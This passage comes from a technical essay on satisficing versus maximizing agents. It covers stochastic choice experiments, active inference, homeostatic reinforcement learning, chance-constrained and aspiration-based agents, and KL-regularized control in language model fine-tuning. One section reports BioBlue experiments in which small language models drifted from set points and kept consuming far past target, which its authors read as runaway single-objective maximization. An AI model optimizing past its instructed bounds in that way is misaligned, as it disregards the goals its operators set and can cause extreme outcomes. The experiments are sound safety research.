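Other groups have since repeated the design. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used new lotteries with 109 students in Rome. Choices varied in 34 percent of easy cases and 38 percent of hard ones when the repetitions were spaced, compared with 20 and 27 percent when they were consecutive. Manghi and colleagues attribute the difference to noise and most of the remaining variation to deliberate mixing. Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tracked people's computer mouse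 movements during the same kind of task and also link the switching to a deliberate process.

### Is it a taste for entropy?

Deliberate mixing is evidence against expected utility, but a matcher would mix on different questions than the students at UCLA did. In one question, they chose between a certain 98 tokens and a certain 103, and nobody switched between consecutive repetitions. In another, they chose between a lottery that paid 38 tokens with probability 3/4 and 77 otherwise, and one that paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. The expected values are 47.75 and 55, a larger gap than in the first question, yet 48 percent switched.

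By contrast, a matcher whose log preference rises in proportion to tokens would choose the 98 tokens more often than the lottery with the lower expected value, at any sharpness. A curved utility can bring the two lotteries closer in expected utility, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. But Agranov and Ortoleva also estimated each student's utility curve from a separate investment task, and differences in expected utility still couldn't explain why students mixed on difficult questions and hardly ever on others. In the Rome experiment, mixing depended on conflicts between prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chance of winning nothing and the chance of the top prize.

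Choices between ordinary goods raise a similar problem. A matcher prefers a fair coin to its favorite prize whenever the favorite is less than four times as probable as the alternative under C. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher found that about a third of people would toss a coin to decide between keeping €7.50 and splitting €10 equally with another person. Only 6 percent chose the coin when the options were money or a mug for themselves. An entropy bonus could account for the low figure only if nearly everyone strongly preferred either the money or the mug. The higher figure fits Machina's example of the mother better, because a coin can be a fair way to decide between two people, and fairness isn't an issue when both prizes would go to the same person.

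People also differ from matchers in how they treat certainty. The French economist Maurice Allais described how many people choose a certain $1 million over a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing, yet choose a 10 percent chance of $5 million over an 11 percent chance of $1 million. This pattern also violates independence. In the first choice, the gamble has an entropy of 0.380 and the certain million has none. In the second, the gamble for $5 million has an entropy of 0.325 and the gamble for $1 million has 0.347. A bonus for entropy would therefore push people toward the gamble in the first choice and slightly away from the larger prize in the second, the reverse of what Allais described.

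At UCLA, students who switched on consecutive questions were somewhat more likely to violate expected utility in questions of this type, with a correlation of 0.22. Agranov and Ortoleva explain both kinds of behavior with a model in which a person is unsure how to value money and so considers several utility functions. For each lottery, the person finds the certain amount that is equally good under each function, then values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. A mixture of two lotteries can look acceptable under every function even when each lottery alone looks bad under one of them, so the person hedges by randomizing. A certain sum has an advantage because it is worth the same under all the functions. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) develops a general theory of such choices, in which people randomize to get the best lottery they can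 make from the available options.

A pure matcher also randomizes deliberately in this general sense, but its particular reason for mixing applies to every kind of outcome. Adding the same amount to every log preference leaves C unchanged, so the bonus for spread should be the same whether people stand to gain or to lose. Early results in Agranov and Ortoleva's survey indicate that the same people who like to randomize over gains dislike it over losses. If that holds up, people's taste for lotteries depends on whether the outcomes are gains or losses, which the entropy of the outcomes can't capture.

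## Set points, acceptable ranges and the pursuit of certainty

Three of the five tests concern what the agent wants: whether more of a good thing stops mattering to it, whether it is indifferent among acceptable options, and whether it can accept a small chance of failure without trying to reduce it. How many of these an agent that regulates its own temperature passes depends on the shape of its preference distribution C and on whether it matches C or maximizes the expected logarithm of C, even though such an agent looks as if it should pass all three.

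### The shape of the preference

Suppose C is a bell curve centered on 37 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree. Its logarithm is

ln C(T) = −2 (T − 37)² + a constant

so 38 degrees scores 2 nats below 37, and 39 degrees scores 8 below. Past the set point, more heat makes things worse, and the agent passes the first test. But an expected utility maximizer whose utility is −(T − 37)² also passes, and it ranks every option exactly as an agent with this C and the evidence objective does. The limit comes from the peak in the curve, not from stating the goal as a distribution.

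The divergence objective changes how precisely the agent wants to hit the set point. Suppose one thermostat keeps the temperature at an average of 37 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another averages 37.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the evidence objective, the first loses 0.02 nats relative to a perfect thermostat and the second about 1.6, so the agent chooses the first. With the divergence objective, both have a risk of about 1.13 nats. The second thermostat's average is too high, while the first thermostat's temperature varies too little, because the preference distribution C has a standard deviation of 0.5.

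Work on the free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, describes homeostasis in a way that allows either reading. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) defines homeostasis as keeping an organism within the bounds of its attracting set, the fairly small set of states that such organisms usually occupy. A fish on dry land, for example, is outside its set. These bounds suggest an acceptable range, but the organism is supposed to stay within them by avoiding surprise, the negative logarithm of a state's probability, and surprise varies inside the set too. With the bell curve above, 36.8 degrees is 0.08 nats more surprising than 37, so an organism that minimized average surprise perfectly would always stay at 37. The paper describes living things as working against random disturbances, which suggests that the variation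 in a real body is what its control has failed to remove, whereas a matcher would treat that variation as part of the goal.

### Homeostasis by maximizing reward

One theory in neuroscience makes the homeostatic maximizer explicit. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an animal learns to collect reward, and reward is whatever brings its body closer to its set points. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, represent the body's condition as a point H with one coordinate for each regulated quantity, such as glucose or temperature. The set point is another point, H*. The animal's drive is a measure of the distance between them:

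D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The constants n and m control how steeply drive rises with distance. With one quantity, n = 4 and m = 2, for example, drive is the square of the deviation. The reward for an outcome that changes the body's condition by K is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

They prove that, if the animal discounts future rewards, a policy that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations from the set point. A version with separate time steps shows why. If γ is the discount factor, so that a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now, then adding up the rewards and collecting terms gives

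total reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive D₀, so it can increase its total reward only by reducing later drive. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total would depend only on its starting and final drive. Suppose its drive starts at 4 and can either fall to 0 and stay there, or rise to 8 and then fall to 0. Both paths earn 4 without discounting. With a γ of 0.9, the direct path still earns 4, but the detour earns −4 + 0.9 × 8 = 3.2. Keramati and Gutkin take this as a reason why animals discount, since an animal that didn't would be indifferent between the direct path and a dangerous detour.

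They also propose that drive is the same thing as surprise, with the probability of a bodily state proportional to exp(−D). This distribution is the preference distribution C, and the reward for an outcome is the increase in ln C that it produces. Their animal therefore has the evidence objective, applied over time with a discount.

It clearly passes the first test. In one simulation, a thirsty agent stops working for water when it reaches its set point, because drinking more would increase its drive again. It stops at the same total whether it drinks all the water or receives half of it directly into the stomach. Animals did the same in the experiment on which the simulation is based.

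The agent is also risk-averse. If drive is the squared deviation from the set point and the agent has a deficit of 10 units, a certain 5 units of food gives a reward of 100 − 25 = 75. An even chance of 10 units or nothing gives an average reward of 50, so the agent takes the certain meal. A matcher with C proportional to exp(−βD) would make the same choice unless its sharpness β were below about 0.028, where the gamble's entropy would outweigh its higher expected drive.

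Having a set point doesn't make an agent a satisficer. The agent treats every deviation from that point as a loss, however small, and it may act even when nothing is currently wrong, to prevent a deviation it expects. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature faded. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

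Keramati and Gutkin contrast their model, in which the animal minimizes its deviation from a set point, with older models of homeostasis, in which it responds only when it falls below the set point. The animal in the older models is closer to a satisficer. Suppose each lever press delivers 1 gram of food for the first hour and an eighth of a gram after that. The older models predict that the animal will switch from one steady rate of pressing to a higher one. Keramati and Gutkin's model predicts a short burst of pressing before the animal settles at the higher rate, because it expects full doses until it learns otherwise and then has a shortfall to make up.

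The set point also protects against excess only if all of the agent's reward depends on its distance from that point. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant bonus T to the reward for very tasty food, regardless of hunger. Their simulated agent then settles above its set point. For example, if drive is the squared deviation from the set point, a one-unit bite taken at the set point increases drive by 1, and the next three bites increase it by 3, 5 and 7. An agent that judges one bite at a time and gets a bonus of 6 per bite will eat three bites too many.

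Later models keep the same structure. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* defines homeostasis as control within a narrow range, but trains its agent to maximize the discounted sum of future rewards.

### Stopping short of certainty

A limit on an agent's utility doesn't limit the effort it will make to be sure of getting that utility. Suppose its utility is 1 if its temperature is in an acceptable range and 0 otherwise. Raising its chance of being in range from 0.999 to 0.99999 still increases its expected utility by 0.00099. If its utility also counts fuel use as a loss, it will stop when burning another liter would lower its expected utility overall. But it will use as much of any uncounted resource as helps it stay in range.

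A matcher can stop earlier. Suppose its C assigns probability 0.95 to "in range" and 0.05 to "out of range". The table compares this matcher's risk with that of one whose C assigns 0.999999 to "in range".

| Chance of being in range | Risk if C has 0.95 in range | Risk if C has 0.999999 in range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.021 | 1.056 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.492 |
| 0.999 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 0.99999 | 0.051 | 0.00001 |
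| 1 | 0.051 | 0.000001 |

With 0.95 in C, the agent has nothing to gain above a 95 percent chance of success. It passes the third test, but only because it aims to fail 5 percent of the time. If it can choose only between 90 percent and 99.9 percent, it chooses 90, and it would even choose 87 percent over certainty. A person who settles for 95 percent would still accept a higher chance if it took no extra effort. This agent would refuse it, which would be unacceptable in a surgical robot.

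The agent also aims for particular kinds of failure. If C divides the 5 percent into 4 percent for a mild chill and 1 percent for a lethal one, an agent that matches C perfectly produces a lethal chill one time in a hundred. A careful designer would make the lethal chill far less probable and leave the mild one at about 5 percent. The agent would then work hard to prevent lethal chills, but it would still try to produce mild ones.

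The second column of risks shows that the agent can also act like a maximizer. If C puts only one part in a million of its probability outside the range, the agent wants to raise its chance of success from 0.999 to 0.99999 and beyond. A designer can cause this without noticing by narrowing the bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the curve puts 4.6 percent of its probability outside the range from 36 to 38 degrees. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 leaves less than one part in a million outside it.

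This agent gains about 0.006 nats by going from a probability of 0.999 to certainty, so it would pay only six cents for that step if a dollar were worth 0.1 nats. The bounded maximizer has just as little to gain. Both stop early if further effort uses up something they care about, and otherwise keep going.

All of this applies to an agent that minimizes risk alone. A standard active inference agent whose designer models failure as noise gets no bonus for spreading its predicted outcomes, so it pursues certainty even when C gives success a probability of 0.95. As with the dial, a matcher can aim for less than certainty only if some policy offers intermediate odds of success.

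### Why the preference can't be zero

A designer might want to rule out bad outcomes by giving them zero probability in C. Any policy that might lead to such an outcome then has infinite risk, because the term Q ln(Q/C) grows without limit as C approaches zero. The same happens when preferences are infinitely sharp. If every policy has some chance of failure, they all have infinite risk and the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

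The penalty is mild even when C gives an outcome a probability just above zero, because it depends on the logarithm of C. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome adds 0.007 nats if C gives that outcome a probability of 10⁻⁶, 0.021 if it gives 10⁻¹², and only 0.223 if it gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The entropy term can easily outweigh a penalty of that size. Suppose C divides nearly all its probability equally among four acceptable outcomes and assigns a disaster a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. One policy always produces the same acceptable outcome and has a risk of ln 4, or 1.386. Another produces all four equally often but causes the disaster one time in a thousand, and has a risk of 0.222. The matcher chooses the second policy. An agent with the evidence objective would choose the first, because it values all four acceptable outcomes equally and the disaster less.

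### Indifference within the range

The second test gives the same result as it did for the four chocolate bars. A matcher wants all four acceptable outcomes in equal shares, while an agent with the evidence objective can take whichever acceptable outcome comes first, as Simon's satisficer does.

The two objectives therefore fail different tests. Given a flat range of acceptable outcomes, an agent with the evidence objective is indifferent within the range but keeps trying to make sure it reaches it. If the unacceptable outcomes are also equally probable under C, its expected log preference rises linearly with its chance of success, so it maximizes that chance. The matcher can stop short of certainty, but it isn't indifferent within the range.

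A designer can get both properties from a matcher by describing outcomes coarsely. If C covers only "in range" and "out of range", as in the table, the agent has no preference about where in the range it ends up. But it still prefers exactly the chance of success that C specifies. It also treats a near miss and a disaster alike unless the designer adds more categories.

### Writing the threshold into the agent

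The matcher gives back extra success because a divergence penalizes a mismatch in either direction. An inequality penalizes only a shortfall. van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference*, replace the preference distribution with a requirement of this kind, called a chance constraint:

probability of being in the safe region ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the tolerated chance of failure. Control engineers already used such constraints, but active inference had no standard way to include them.

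The agent first predicts the future without the constraint, and corrects the prediction only if it violates the constraint. Let Φ be the predicted probability of the safe region. The agent multiplies the probability of everything inside the region by (1 − ε)/Φ and of everything outside by ε/(1 − Φ), so that the total inside becomes 1 − ε. For example, if Φ is 0.90 and ε is 0.01, it multiplies the inside by 1.1 and the outside by 0.1, which raises the total inside to 0.99. It then works backward to find an action that would make the corrected prediction come true, and repeats the process until the action stops changing. Because exact rescaling leaves a jump at the edge of the region, the agent approximates the result with a bell curve and corrects it again if necessary.

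Van de Laar and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1 in gusty wind, with an ε of 0.01. The drone knew its height and the wind's average and variance. When it looks one step ahead and the wind averages zero, it needs to be at a height of about 2.04 to have a 99 percent chance of staying above 1. It climbs if it is below that threshold and otherwise does nothing. The threshold is higher when the wind is more variable, when ε is smaller or when the drone looks further ahead.

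They compared it with an active inference agent whose goal was a bell curve centered on a height of 2, with 1 percent of its probability below 1. At low heights the two drones behaved alike. Above 2, the bell-curve drone flew back down, using effort to lose height that was harmless. In ten thousand simulated runs, which included a spell of downward wind, the drone with the constraint mostly kept its failure rate below 1 percent, while the bell-curve drone consistently exceeded that rate.

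The second result is less informative than the first about thresholds as such. The bell curve had a variance of 0.185 and the wind had a variance of 0.2, so a drone held at an average height of exactly 2 would drop below 1 about 1.3 percent of the time. Centering the goal slightly higher would have fixed that, but the drone would still have flown down whenever it was above the center.

The drone with the constraint passes all three tests. Extra height doesn't matter to it, it treats all sufficiently safe heights alike, and it doesn't try to eliminate the last 1 percent of risk or try to fail. But the constraint doesn't determine how an agent chooses among the options it allows. This drone had only a mild preference for small movements, so it stayed put. An agent that also wanted to deliver as many parcels as possible would fly as low as the constraint allowed if that saved time, and would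 accept the full 1 percent risk. It would still be a maximizer, subject to one constraint.

The SatisfIA project, which designs AI agents that don't maximize, goes further and gives the agent no quantity to maximize in its main task. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose goal is an aspiration, a set of acceptable values for one or more running totals. If the agent is told to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most a euro each, the set contains every combination of ten pieces that costs at most ten euros in total. The agent only has to make the expected totals fall inside this set, so it has no reason to spend less than ten euros or to favor either fruit.

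To plan, it works out which expected totals are achievable from each state and after each action. Its algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. In the current state, the agent has an aspiration for the totals it will accumulate from now on.
2. It gives each candidate action an aspiration of its own, which must be achievable after that action. It sets probabilities for the actions so that the average of their aspirations lies inside the current one.
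3. It draws an action with those probabilities.
4. For each state that might follow, it sets an achievable aspiration. What it gains on the way plus these new aspirations must average out inside the action's aspiration.
5. It acts, observes which state follows, and continues with the aspiration for that state.

Each step keeps the aspiration achievable and the average inside the previous set, so the expected totals of the whole run lie inside the original aspiration set. This guarantee holds whenever the original set overlaps with what the agent can achieve, assuming the agent has a correct model, sees its current state and never returns to an earlier one. Computing the exact sets of achievable totals would be slow, so Dima and colleagues approximate them with simpler shapes (triangles, if there are two totals) whose corners come from a few reference policies. Planning time then grows in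 proportion to the number of possible transitions.

The guarantee covers only averages, so an agent can fulfill its aspiration without ever bringing home the target amount. Suppose the target is 6 kilograms of firewood. The agent's first stop yields 2 or 6 kilograms with equal probability, and afterwards it can gather up to 4 more. The achievable expected totals run from 4 to 8, with 6 halfway between them. If the reference policies are "gather nothing more" and "gather as much as possible", the published method sets the new aspiration halfway along the remaining range, at 2 more kilograms in either case. The agent then comes home with 4 or 8 kilograms, which average 6 and so fulfill its aspiration. The general algorithm would also allow it to gather 4 more after a small find and none after a large one, bringing home 6 every time.

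Constraining only the average temperature could be fatal for a body, since 30 and 44 degrees average 37. A designer can prevent this by limiting the expected value of a different total. One option is the squared deviation from 37. Another is a count that goes up by one if the agent ends outside the safe range. Limiting that count's expected value to 0.05 is equivalent to a chance constraint, since it caps the probability of ending outside the range at 5%.

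The agent can usually fulfill an aspiration in several ways, and Dima and colleagues use this freedom for safety. The agent picks one candidate action by any rule the designer likes, such as a preference for conservative behavior. It then adds other candidates to bring the average back inside the aspiration, and gives the first candidate as much probability as it can. The first three tests therefore don't describe the agent completely. If the designer's rule were to pick whatever earns the most money, the agent would optimize for money within its aspiration.

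Dima and colleagues place their design between two other ways of stating goals. They consider a single number too restrictive, and the set of all probability distributions, which active inference uses, too wide for studying many aspects of such agents. An aspiration specifies what is acceptable and leaves the rest of the distribution open, whereas a matcher needs a target for everything C covers.

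### Language models with set points

These designs calculate their choices from a stated goal. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, receives its goal as text. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether two such models could hold quantities at set points over a long series of decisions. Pihlakas favors set-point goals for AI, partly because he expects them to give an agent less incentive for extreme behavior.

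At each step, the model read the current levels and the reward for its last action, and replied with the amounts to consume. Random changes also pushed the levels up and down. The reward was highest at the set point and fell on both sides. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small models from 2024, and each did ten trials of 100 steps on every task.

Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities they often failed, usually after a good start. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was close to both targets at step 41 but kept consuming the second resource and finished 227 units above target. In another, it was 287 units too high at step 28. Soon afterwards it began to increase its consumption by five units at a time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, and it ended almost 11,000 units above target. It kept the first quantity within a few units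 of its target for most of that time.

In another task, the model had 10 units to divide at each step between two goals with diminishing returns and no upper limit. If returns follow a square root, for example, an even split earns 4.47 and putting everything into one goal earns 3.16. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first goal from step 11 to the end, with at most brief interruptions. The second goal's total stayed at 154 while the first passed 1,000. An explicit hint to balance the goals improved results considerably but didn't prevent every such failure.

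In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that some trials went well to the end, but that models that started to run away usually didn't recover. They suspect that the models fall back on unbounded maximization of a single objective. They also describe eight grid-world environments that Pihlakas helped develop to test agents for similar failures, such as maximizing a quantity that has a set point or depleting a shared resource.

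The published tables contain only selected failures and no overall scores, so they don't show how common the problem was. Current models may also behave differently. The interpretation is open to doubt too. An agent that maximized the reward it received would have stopped at the set point, because every unit beyond it lowered the reward. GPT-4o mini kept consuming as its reward fell, so it was not maximizing the objective in its instructions.

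Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer another explanation that fits the sequence of 15, 20 and 25 at least as well. Language models tend to continue patterns, so a model that has just given a series of rising numbers may produce the next one regardless of the consequences. An active inference agent uses C in scoring every policy it considers, whereas a set point in a prompt is one part of a long text, and after fifty steps most of that text is the model's own earlier answers and their results.

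## KL-regularized control and bounded rationality

Developers can also give a language model a goal by training it, and many use a form of KL-regularized control. They reward the model for good answers and subtract a penalty, measured with a KL divergence, for departing from how it wrote before the training. This penalty compares the model's behavior with a default, whereas active inference compares an agent's predicted outcomes with its preferred ones.

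### Steering at a price

The method comes from control engineering and is older than language models. *Latent Kullback Leibler Control for Continuous-State Systems using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Matsubara, Gómez and Kappen, 2014) summarizes a class of problems that Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2006. In these problems, a system has passive dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from each state to the next if nobody intervenes. The controller replaces these probabilities with its own. Its cost at each step is a term that depends on the state, plus the KL divergence of its probabilities from the passive ones. The divergence is zero if the controller leaves the passive dynamics unchanged, small if it changes them slightly, and infinite if it allows a transition that they rule out.

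Suppose a boat left to drift ends up in the reeds with probability 0.9 and at a dock with probability 0.1. Reaching the dock is worth 2 nats, and reaching the reeds is worth nothing.

| Chance of reaching the dock | Expected reward | Cost of steering | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (drifting) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 1.60 | 1.36 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

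The best choice is to steer just enough to reach the dock 45 percent of the time. This figure comes from multiplying each outcome's passive probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. The dock gets 0.1 × exp(2) = 0.739 and the reeds get 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the dock's share is 0.739/1.639, or 0.451.

Over many steps, the controller multiplies the passive probability of each next state by that state's desirability, which is the exponential of minus its expected future cost. The equation for the best plan is linear in desirability, so ordinary matrix methods can solve it, which is why engineers call these problems linearly solvable.

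Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) apply the same rule to whole trajectories in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*. The optimal probability of a trajectory is proportional to its probability under the passive dynamics times the exponential of minus its total cost. In one example, a planner must move a tower of four blocks to the opposite side of a ring with four locations, shifting one block at a time to a neighboring location. The solution gives equal probability to moving the first block left or right, because both are equally good. A planner that only minimized the cost of states could go left every time.

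### The same divergence with a different reference

The boat's controller maximizes a reward minus a KL divergence, and an active inference agent minimizes a KL divergence from its preferences. The two are closely related. Let p₀ be the reference distribution, U the utility and 1/β the weight of the penalty. The agent maximizes

Σ Q(x) U(x) − (1/β) KL[Q||p₀]

Now define a target distribution by reweighting the reference:

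P*(x) = p₀(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives βU(x) = ln P*(x) − ln p₀(x) + ln Z. Multiplying the objective by β and substituting this for βU, the terms in ln p₀ cancel, which leaves

ln Z − KL[Q||P*]

Since ln Z doesn't depend on Q, maximizing utility minus the penalty is the same as minimizing the divergence from P*. This holds for every Q, so it still applies when the agent can choose only among a few policies.

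If the default distribution p₀ is uniform over outcomes, P* is proportional to exp(βU). P* is then the preference distribution C with sharpness β, and the KL divergence from P* is the risk term in active inference. A pure matcher is therefore a KL-regularized agent whose default makes every outcome equally likely.

Many combinations of default and utility produce the same target. For example, an agent with a target of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B could have a uniform default and value A at 2.197 nats more than B, or it could produce A 90% of the time by default and have no preference between them. The two agents respond differently when circumstances change.

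For example, if the current shifts so that the drifting boat reaches the dock half the time, the KL controller raises the chance of docking from 45 to 88 percent. A matcher whose C fixes the probability of docking at 45.1 percent would steer away from the dock to bring the chance back down. If neither the dock nor the reeds had any value, the controller would let the boat drift, while a matcher with even preferences would steer to make both outcomes equally likely.

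The KL controller therefore passes the fifth test, staying near a default, in a way that the matcher doesn't. It departs from its default only when the gain in expected utility outweighs the KL penalty, and larger departures require larger gains. Because the penalty is an average, it can still allow large changes to the probabilities of rare events. An active inference agent reweights its habit in the same way, with −G in place of the utility.

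*Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) points out another consequence of keeping utility and prior separate. The agent can improve its default behavior without changing what it values, whereas active inference combines utility and prior into one fixed desired distribution. If the agent often has to steer toward the dock, it can make a gentle turn in that direction part of its default and incur a smaller KL penalty each time.

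### A price for thinking

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun interpret the KL term as a penalty for deliberation. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives the example of an antelope that would be eaten before it chose an escape route if it considered every one. Ortega and Braun model a decision as a change in the agent's choice probabilities from before it deliberates to after. Their earlier paper, *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), calls the starting probabilities an "initial default policy".

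The penalty for thinking follows from three requirements: it depends only on the probability of what the agent singles out, it is higher for less probable things, and the penalties for successive steps add up. Only a multiple of the negative logarithm satisfies all three. Singling out one of eight equally likely options takes three halvings, so its penalty is three times that of singling out one of two (ln 8 = 3 ln 2). If β is very large, the penalty is almost zero and the agent maximizes utility. If β is zero, the agent acts on its default.

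*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) connects the KL penalty on deliberation to a random search. If an agent draws options at random until it hits a target that has probability p, it needs 1/p draws on average, and the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 draws to 20 therefore adds 0.693/β to the penalty, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. The second increase takes a thousand times as many extra draws, so the KL term isn't a good measure of the time an agent spends thinking.

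### Is that a stopping rule?

An agent passes the fourth test if it stops searching once it has a good option. Even an agent that is penalized for deliberating may fail, depending on how it decides when to stop.

Ortega and Braun consider an agent that draws numbered balls from an urn and keeps the highest number seen so far. Each extra draw helps less than the one before. In their example, with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, it is best to stop after about 35 draws. An agent that calculates this stopping point is maximizing, like Simon's seller with the calculated acceptance price, and has solved a harder problem than finding the highest number. The calculation also takes effort, so the agent would next have to decide how long to spend on it, and so on without end.

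Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent can't reason about its own limits. It searches for the best option until its resources run out. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) describes how the interrupted planner will appear to an observer to be trading utility against information costs. But this agent stops because it ran out of time, whether or not it has found a good option, and it would keep searching if it had more time.

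The 2015 paper also contains a procedure that looks more like satisficing. The agent draws an option from its default distribution and accepts it with probability

exp(β(U − U*))

where U* is an aspiration level. If it rejects the option, it draws another, and it stops at the first one it accepts. Ortega and colleagues prove that this produces exactly the reweighted distribution P*, even though the agent never looks at most of the options.

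In a simulation, an agent chose among a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. At a sharpness of 10, it inspected about 19 policies on average and got an average utility of 0.89. At a sharpness of 100, it inspected about 199 and got 0.99. The search would take just as long with a billion policies if good ones were equally common.

This agent's procedure passes the fourth test, but its standard isn't "good enough" in Simon's sense. The proof requires U* to be at least the utility of the best option. With U* at 1 and a sharpness of 10, the agent rejects a policy worth 0.9 on 63 percent of the times it draws one, and it occasionally accepts a policy worth 0.5. If we lower U* to 0.8, make the agent accept everything at or above that level, and keep the sharpness high, it becomes Simon's satisficer. It then takes the first policy worth at least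 0.8 and needs only nine or ten draws on average. But its choices no longer follow P*, so they no longer maximize utility minus the KL penalty.

The objective also does not require the agent to search in this way. Kappen and his co-authors solve small block-stacking problems by exact calculation, which accounts for every possible trajectory. They estimate that this would need about 15 gigabytes of memory for four blocks, six locations and eleven time steps. The KL penalty discourages their planner from departing from the passive dynamics, but it does not limit how much the planner computes. A penalty on deliberation describes the choices of an agent with limited resources, but a designer who wants the agent to stop early must build the stopping rule separately.

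### Kuhn's bridge to active inference

Kuhn uses this theory to connect expected utility with active inference. He starts with an expected utility maximizer and limits how far, in nats, deliberation can move its predicted distribution from the one it began with. The best distribution within the limit is the original one reweighted by exp(βU). Kuhn then uses this distribution as the agent's preference distribution C and substitutes it into the objective, which becomes the risk, KL[Q||C]. When an active inference agent observes states directly, its expected free energy equals this risk, so it chooses the same actions as the bounded utility maximizer.

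The equivalence relies on Kuhn's explicit assumption that C is the same for every action. The distribution he starts from does depend on the action, because different actions lead to different places. If that dependence remained, ln Z would also differ between actions and would not cancel when they are compared. At a sharpness of 1, Kuhn's paraglider would then prefer the taller mountain, with a ln Z of 0.87 against 0.71, although the active inference agent is indifferent. The equivalence is exact for an agent whose default distribution is the same for every action.

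When observations reveal the state only partly, Kuhn's bounded agent minimizes G minus the ambiguity, which is just the risk. It is therefore a pure matcher and would differ from the standard agent on the noisy version of the fairground machine. Kuhn relates the two agents' objectives but doesn't address computational efficiency, so his account leaves open how much computation either agent does.

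### Language models with a KL penalty

Many developers fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then train the language model to write texts that score highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the penalty, the best possible model would write the single highest-scoring text every time. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training explored every text.

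With the penalty, the ideal model is P*, with the original model as p₀ and the reward in place of utility. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating, in which the original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as evidence, and P* is the posterior. They argue that reward maximization isn't what makes the method work, because training on reward alone degrades the text, while other methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning do about as well. In their view, frameworks such as active inference avoid collapse naturally because they treat the agent as a model of a distribution.

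They acknowledge that this account gives little guidance on how strong the penalty should be. The penalty may also matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that adding one often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. At the same distance, models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the reward measured in training, but no higher on the true reward.

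One of Korbak and colleagues' examples comes close to satisficing. In it, a chatbot must never curse but can otherwise behave normally. They suggest a target distribution that gives zero probability to texts with curses and keeps all other texts in their original proportions. A KL-penalized model approaches this target as β becomes very large if clean texts get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Like Simon's two-valued pay-off, this reward treats all acceptable outcomes alike, and the penalty preserves the original proportions among them. The model passes the second and fifth tests in this respect, but it fails the third because its probability of cursing falls to zero in the limit.

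### Designed to collapse

The same result is a fault to a developer who wants variety. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that a perfectly trained model would often give the same kind of answer repeatedly. A mode is a peak of a distribution, and a model has mode collapse when it produces only one of several kinds of good answer.

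Their analysis compares the probabilities of two answers under the target:

ln( P*(y₁) / P*(y₂) ) = ln( p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂) ) + β(R(y₁) − R(y₂))

If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, the last term is zero. So if the original model gives one of them 15 times as often as the other, it will still do so after ideal training, whatever the weight of the penalty.

If the rewards differ, β determines how much the difference matters. GX-Chen and colleagues call a penalty weight of 0.001 common. This is equivalent to a sharpness of 1,000, at which a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. In an example where the more familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one has a reward of 1, the rarer answer becomes the more likely one when sharpness rises above about 7.6. The model gives both answers often only near that value. At a sharpness of 1,000, it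 behaves like a reward maximizer despite the penalty.

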